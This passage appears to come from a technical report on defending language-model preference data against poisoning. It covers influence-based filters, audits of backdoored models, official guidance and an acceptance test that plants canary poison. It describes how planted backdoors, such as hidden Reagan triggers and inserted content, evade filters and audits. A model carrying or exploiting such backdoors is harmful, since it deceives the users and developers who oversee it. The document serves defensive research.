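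μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If both error rates are 50%, the distributions are indistinguishable at that threshold and μ is 0. If both are 16%, μ is about 2. The method tries many thresholds and keeps the μ furthest from zero.

Using the whole distribution can reveal an example that matters only at certain points in training. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden to a public instruction dataset. One answer, a story about Biden's childhood, scored 0.04 with LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities, and 2.64 with f-INE. f-INE placed more than 60% of the poisoned examples among the 20% it ranked as most influential, compared with 44% for LESS. Its scores also varied 64% less across three training runs.

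The improvement is useful but limited. A filter that deleted the top 20% of the dataset could still leave almost 20 of the 50 poisoned examples. Panda and colleagues also knew the bias in advance and measured influence on test questions written to reveal it. They did not test preference pairs.

A developer can reduce the effect of chance on the scores by training the scoring model three times with different seeds. A pair that scores among the worst 5% in every run is a much better candidate for deletion than one that does so in only one. Totals for a whole source should vary less than scores for single pairs, because some of the random errors cancel.

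### Reviewing the flags and retraining

Reviewers should choose the better answer without seeing the original label or the filter's score. If they choose the answer that the original label rejected, the developer can swap the label. The developer should mix some verified pairs into the queue, because reviewers who know that every pair is suspect may start finding faults in good ones.

After retraining, the developer compares the model with one trained after removing pairs at random. The random removal should take as many pairs from each category as the filter did, so that the comparison tests whether the filter chose the right pairs within each category. A single run of each is not enough. With three runs of each, the difference between the averages has to exceed about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If the rate of harmful compliance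 has a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs, an improvement of two points could still be luck.

### Auditing the finished model

An audit of the trained model may reveal poison that the filter missed, but its success depends on asking about the right behaviour. Draganov and colleagues audited models that had learned to express love for Ronald Reagan from Phantom Transfer data, which had survived every filter they tried. They asked questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had GPT-5 judge whether something seemed wrong with the answers. GPT-5 flagged 100% of the evaluations of these models and 30% of those of a clean model.

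In another audit, the model continued an answer that began with words such as "My loyalty is to", with mixed results. Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions another, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores.

The direct questions had an advantage because they asked about the model's favourites, which the attack had changed. Both they and the audit that started the model's answers did much worse on a backdoored model that favoured Catholicism only when the prompt mentioned Reagan. The 30% rate for the clean model means that a single flag is weak evidence, so the developer has to ask a clean model the same questions and compare the rates.

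Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, had more success by comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. Their attacks made Llama 3.1 8B insert certain content, such as the name of a country, whenever it did a particular task, such as writing a short verse. Each of the 108 models in the main test was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

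The audit first measures how differently the original and fine-tuned models predict the next word on prompts from 141 tasks, and picks the three tasks with the largest differences. Both models then write 90 responses for each of these tasks. The audit flags the fine-tuned model if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its responses and none of the original model's.

The audit identified the poisoned task in 56 of the 108 models. Many of the attacks it missed had barely worked. It identified the task in 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time. It flagged one of 30 clean models.

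The auditor's list of tasks needs to include the poisoned one. When Sun and colleagues removed that task, the audit judged 100 of the 108 poisoned models to be clean. More varied clean training data also made the attack harder to detect. With 40 or 100 tasks in the clean data instead of 20, the audit identified the poisoned task in at most two of 12 models, down from eight. Checking the top ten tasks instead of the top three brought the number back to eight, but that stage then took about three times as much computation.

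These models learned from example answers, not preference pairs, and the audit searches for repeated wording. A model that has learned through DPO to comply with dangerous requests may word each answer differently, so the audit could miss it. The developer could still compare the models from before and after DPO, but count refusals for each type of request instead of searching for phrases.

### What official guidance and developers leave out

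NSA and its partners recommend detecting and removing anomalies, cleaning the data before every training run, and combining several models. They call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and would like data curators to provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. But they do not ask developers to measure how many good examples a filter deletes, or to test the filter against an attacker who knows how it works. This is a serious gap for preference data, because correct refusals may be rare enough to look like anomalies.

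Two other parts of the advice fit preference data poorly. The agencies suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison, but Hillel and colleagues found that extra clean ratings did not weaken their attack. The agencies also suggest that an abrupt change in a system's performance points to an attack, while a gradual one points to a natural change in the data. But a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

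NIST is more demanding about testing. It recommends that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it, and that they measure its benefits and drawbacks together. But its taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" how an organisation should decide whether to use a system, so it sets no thresholds for passing.

NIST is preparing more detailed guidance, in the form of sets of security controls that cover training and test data. Its January outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), includes a planned report for AI developers. The European standards body ETSI has published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). According to AI News, the standard creates a role for data custodians and requires some companies to document where their training data came from.

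NIST notes that few developers of large general-purpose models publish key details of their data sources. Some do describe how they filter preference data. For example, LLM-jp published its score thresholds and length limit, and the Olmo 3 developers described their topic filters. Outsiders can learn from such rules what kinds of pairs a developer removes, but to judge the filter they would also need to know how much planted poison got through and how many correct refusals were lost.

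### An acceptance test

Suppose the developer makes a test copy of the 100,000 pairs and plants 600 poisoned ones, as many as an attacker with six accounts could supply under the limit of 100 pairs per account. The poison is a harmless pattern in which the chosen answer mentions an invented brand of tea whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase. NIST describes a similar technique in privacy research, where auditors insert artificial examples called canaries and check whether the model reveals them.

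The developer also plants 400 verified refusals, 50 for each of eight kinds of danger, in the same format as the rest of the data. The people who run the filter do not know which pairs are planted. Someone else then trains a model on the unfiltered copy. If that model mentions the tea in fewer than half of its answers to prompts containing the phrase, the poison was too weak to test the filter.

| Measure | Pass mark |
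|---|---|
| Planted poison deleted | at least 540 of 600 |
| Verified refusals kept | at least 380 of 400, and at least 45 of 50 for each kind of danger |
| Mentions of the tea after the phrase | at most 2 points above a model trained without the poison |
| Harmful compliance and needless refusals | no worse than after random removal, allowing for variation between runs |
| Adaptive tester | no working backdoor in ten attempts with 600 pairs each |

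The threshold for poison allows 60 poisoned pairs to remain after cleaning, which is fewer than the 100 ratings that Hillel and colleagues used to plant a false headline. Nobody has shown that 60 is safe, so the developer also has to test the retrained model.

Each kind of danger has its own pass mark because a filter can pass the overall mark while removing too many refusals for one kind. Suppose a filter keeps 97% of the refusals for seven kinds of danger but only 80% for the eighth. It would pass the overall mark about half the time, but would fall short of the eighth kind's mark of 45 out of 50 about 95% of the time.

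All the marks apply to the same version of the filter at the same threshold. Otherwise the developer could pass the poison test with a strict threshold and the refusal test with a loose one. Three attempts might go like this:

| Version of the filter | Poison deleted | Refusals kept | Worst kind of danger | Adaptive tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 570 of 600 | 352 of 400 | 38 of 50 | not run |
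| Looser threshold | 549 of 600 | 383 of 400 | 40 of 50 | not run |
| Looser threshold, better reference set | 552 of 600 | 390 of 400 | 47 of 50 | 1 of 10 attempts worked |

The second version fails because the reference set has no refusals for one kind of danger. Adding those refusals fixes this, but the adaptive tester, who knows the scoring method and the reference set, still gets one backdoor through. The developer repeats the test with 300 pairs per attempt, and none of the ten attempts works. The filter may therefore be good enough if the developer can stop one person from running more than three accounts, but otherwise it needs more work.

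Even ten failures in ten attempts are limited evidence. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, and a real attacker needs to succeed only once. But the tester knows far more than most real attackers would.

Passing the test also only covers the kinds of attack that the developer tried. Poison about tea does not conflict with any safety pairs, so a filter might handle it differently from a backdoor that makes the model comply with dangerous requests. The developer should repeat the test with flipped safety labels, on a model that nobody outside the test can use. NIST cites a theoretical result that backdoors cannot be distinguished from natural patterns in the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. This means that no set of planted examples can rule out every backdoor.

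The developer has to repeat the test after changing the starting model, the mix of suppliers or the filter. Influence rankings differ between models, so a filter that passed with one model may fail with another.

### Should the filter be secret?

Developers can make some attacks harder by keeping secret which models they use. Draganov and colleagues screened their poisoned answers with the same model that later served as a judge. A real attacker could do this only after finding out which judge the developer used. In Jian and Yang's study, images prepared for one model often failed to poison another.

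A developer cannot count on keeping a filter's design secret. Staff leave, contractors work for several companies, and a supplier can learn a lot by watching which pairs the developer rejects. An annotator who sees a decision on each of 1,200 pairs has effectively run 1,200 tests of the filter. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding faults and makes it difficult to provide the evidence that NSA and its partners want.

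Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Under the same principle, a developer cleaning data can publish the general method and the test results, including how many good refusals the filter deleted. The developer can keep the reference set, the exact thresholds, the random seeds and the planted pairs secret, and replace them after a leak. Suppliers still need to know why the developer refused to pay for their work, but the developer can give them reasons for a whole batch some weeks later, instead of an immediate verdict on each pair.
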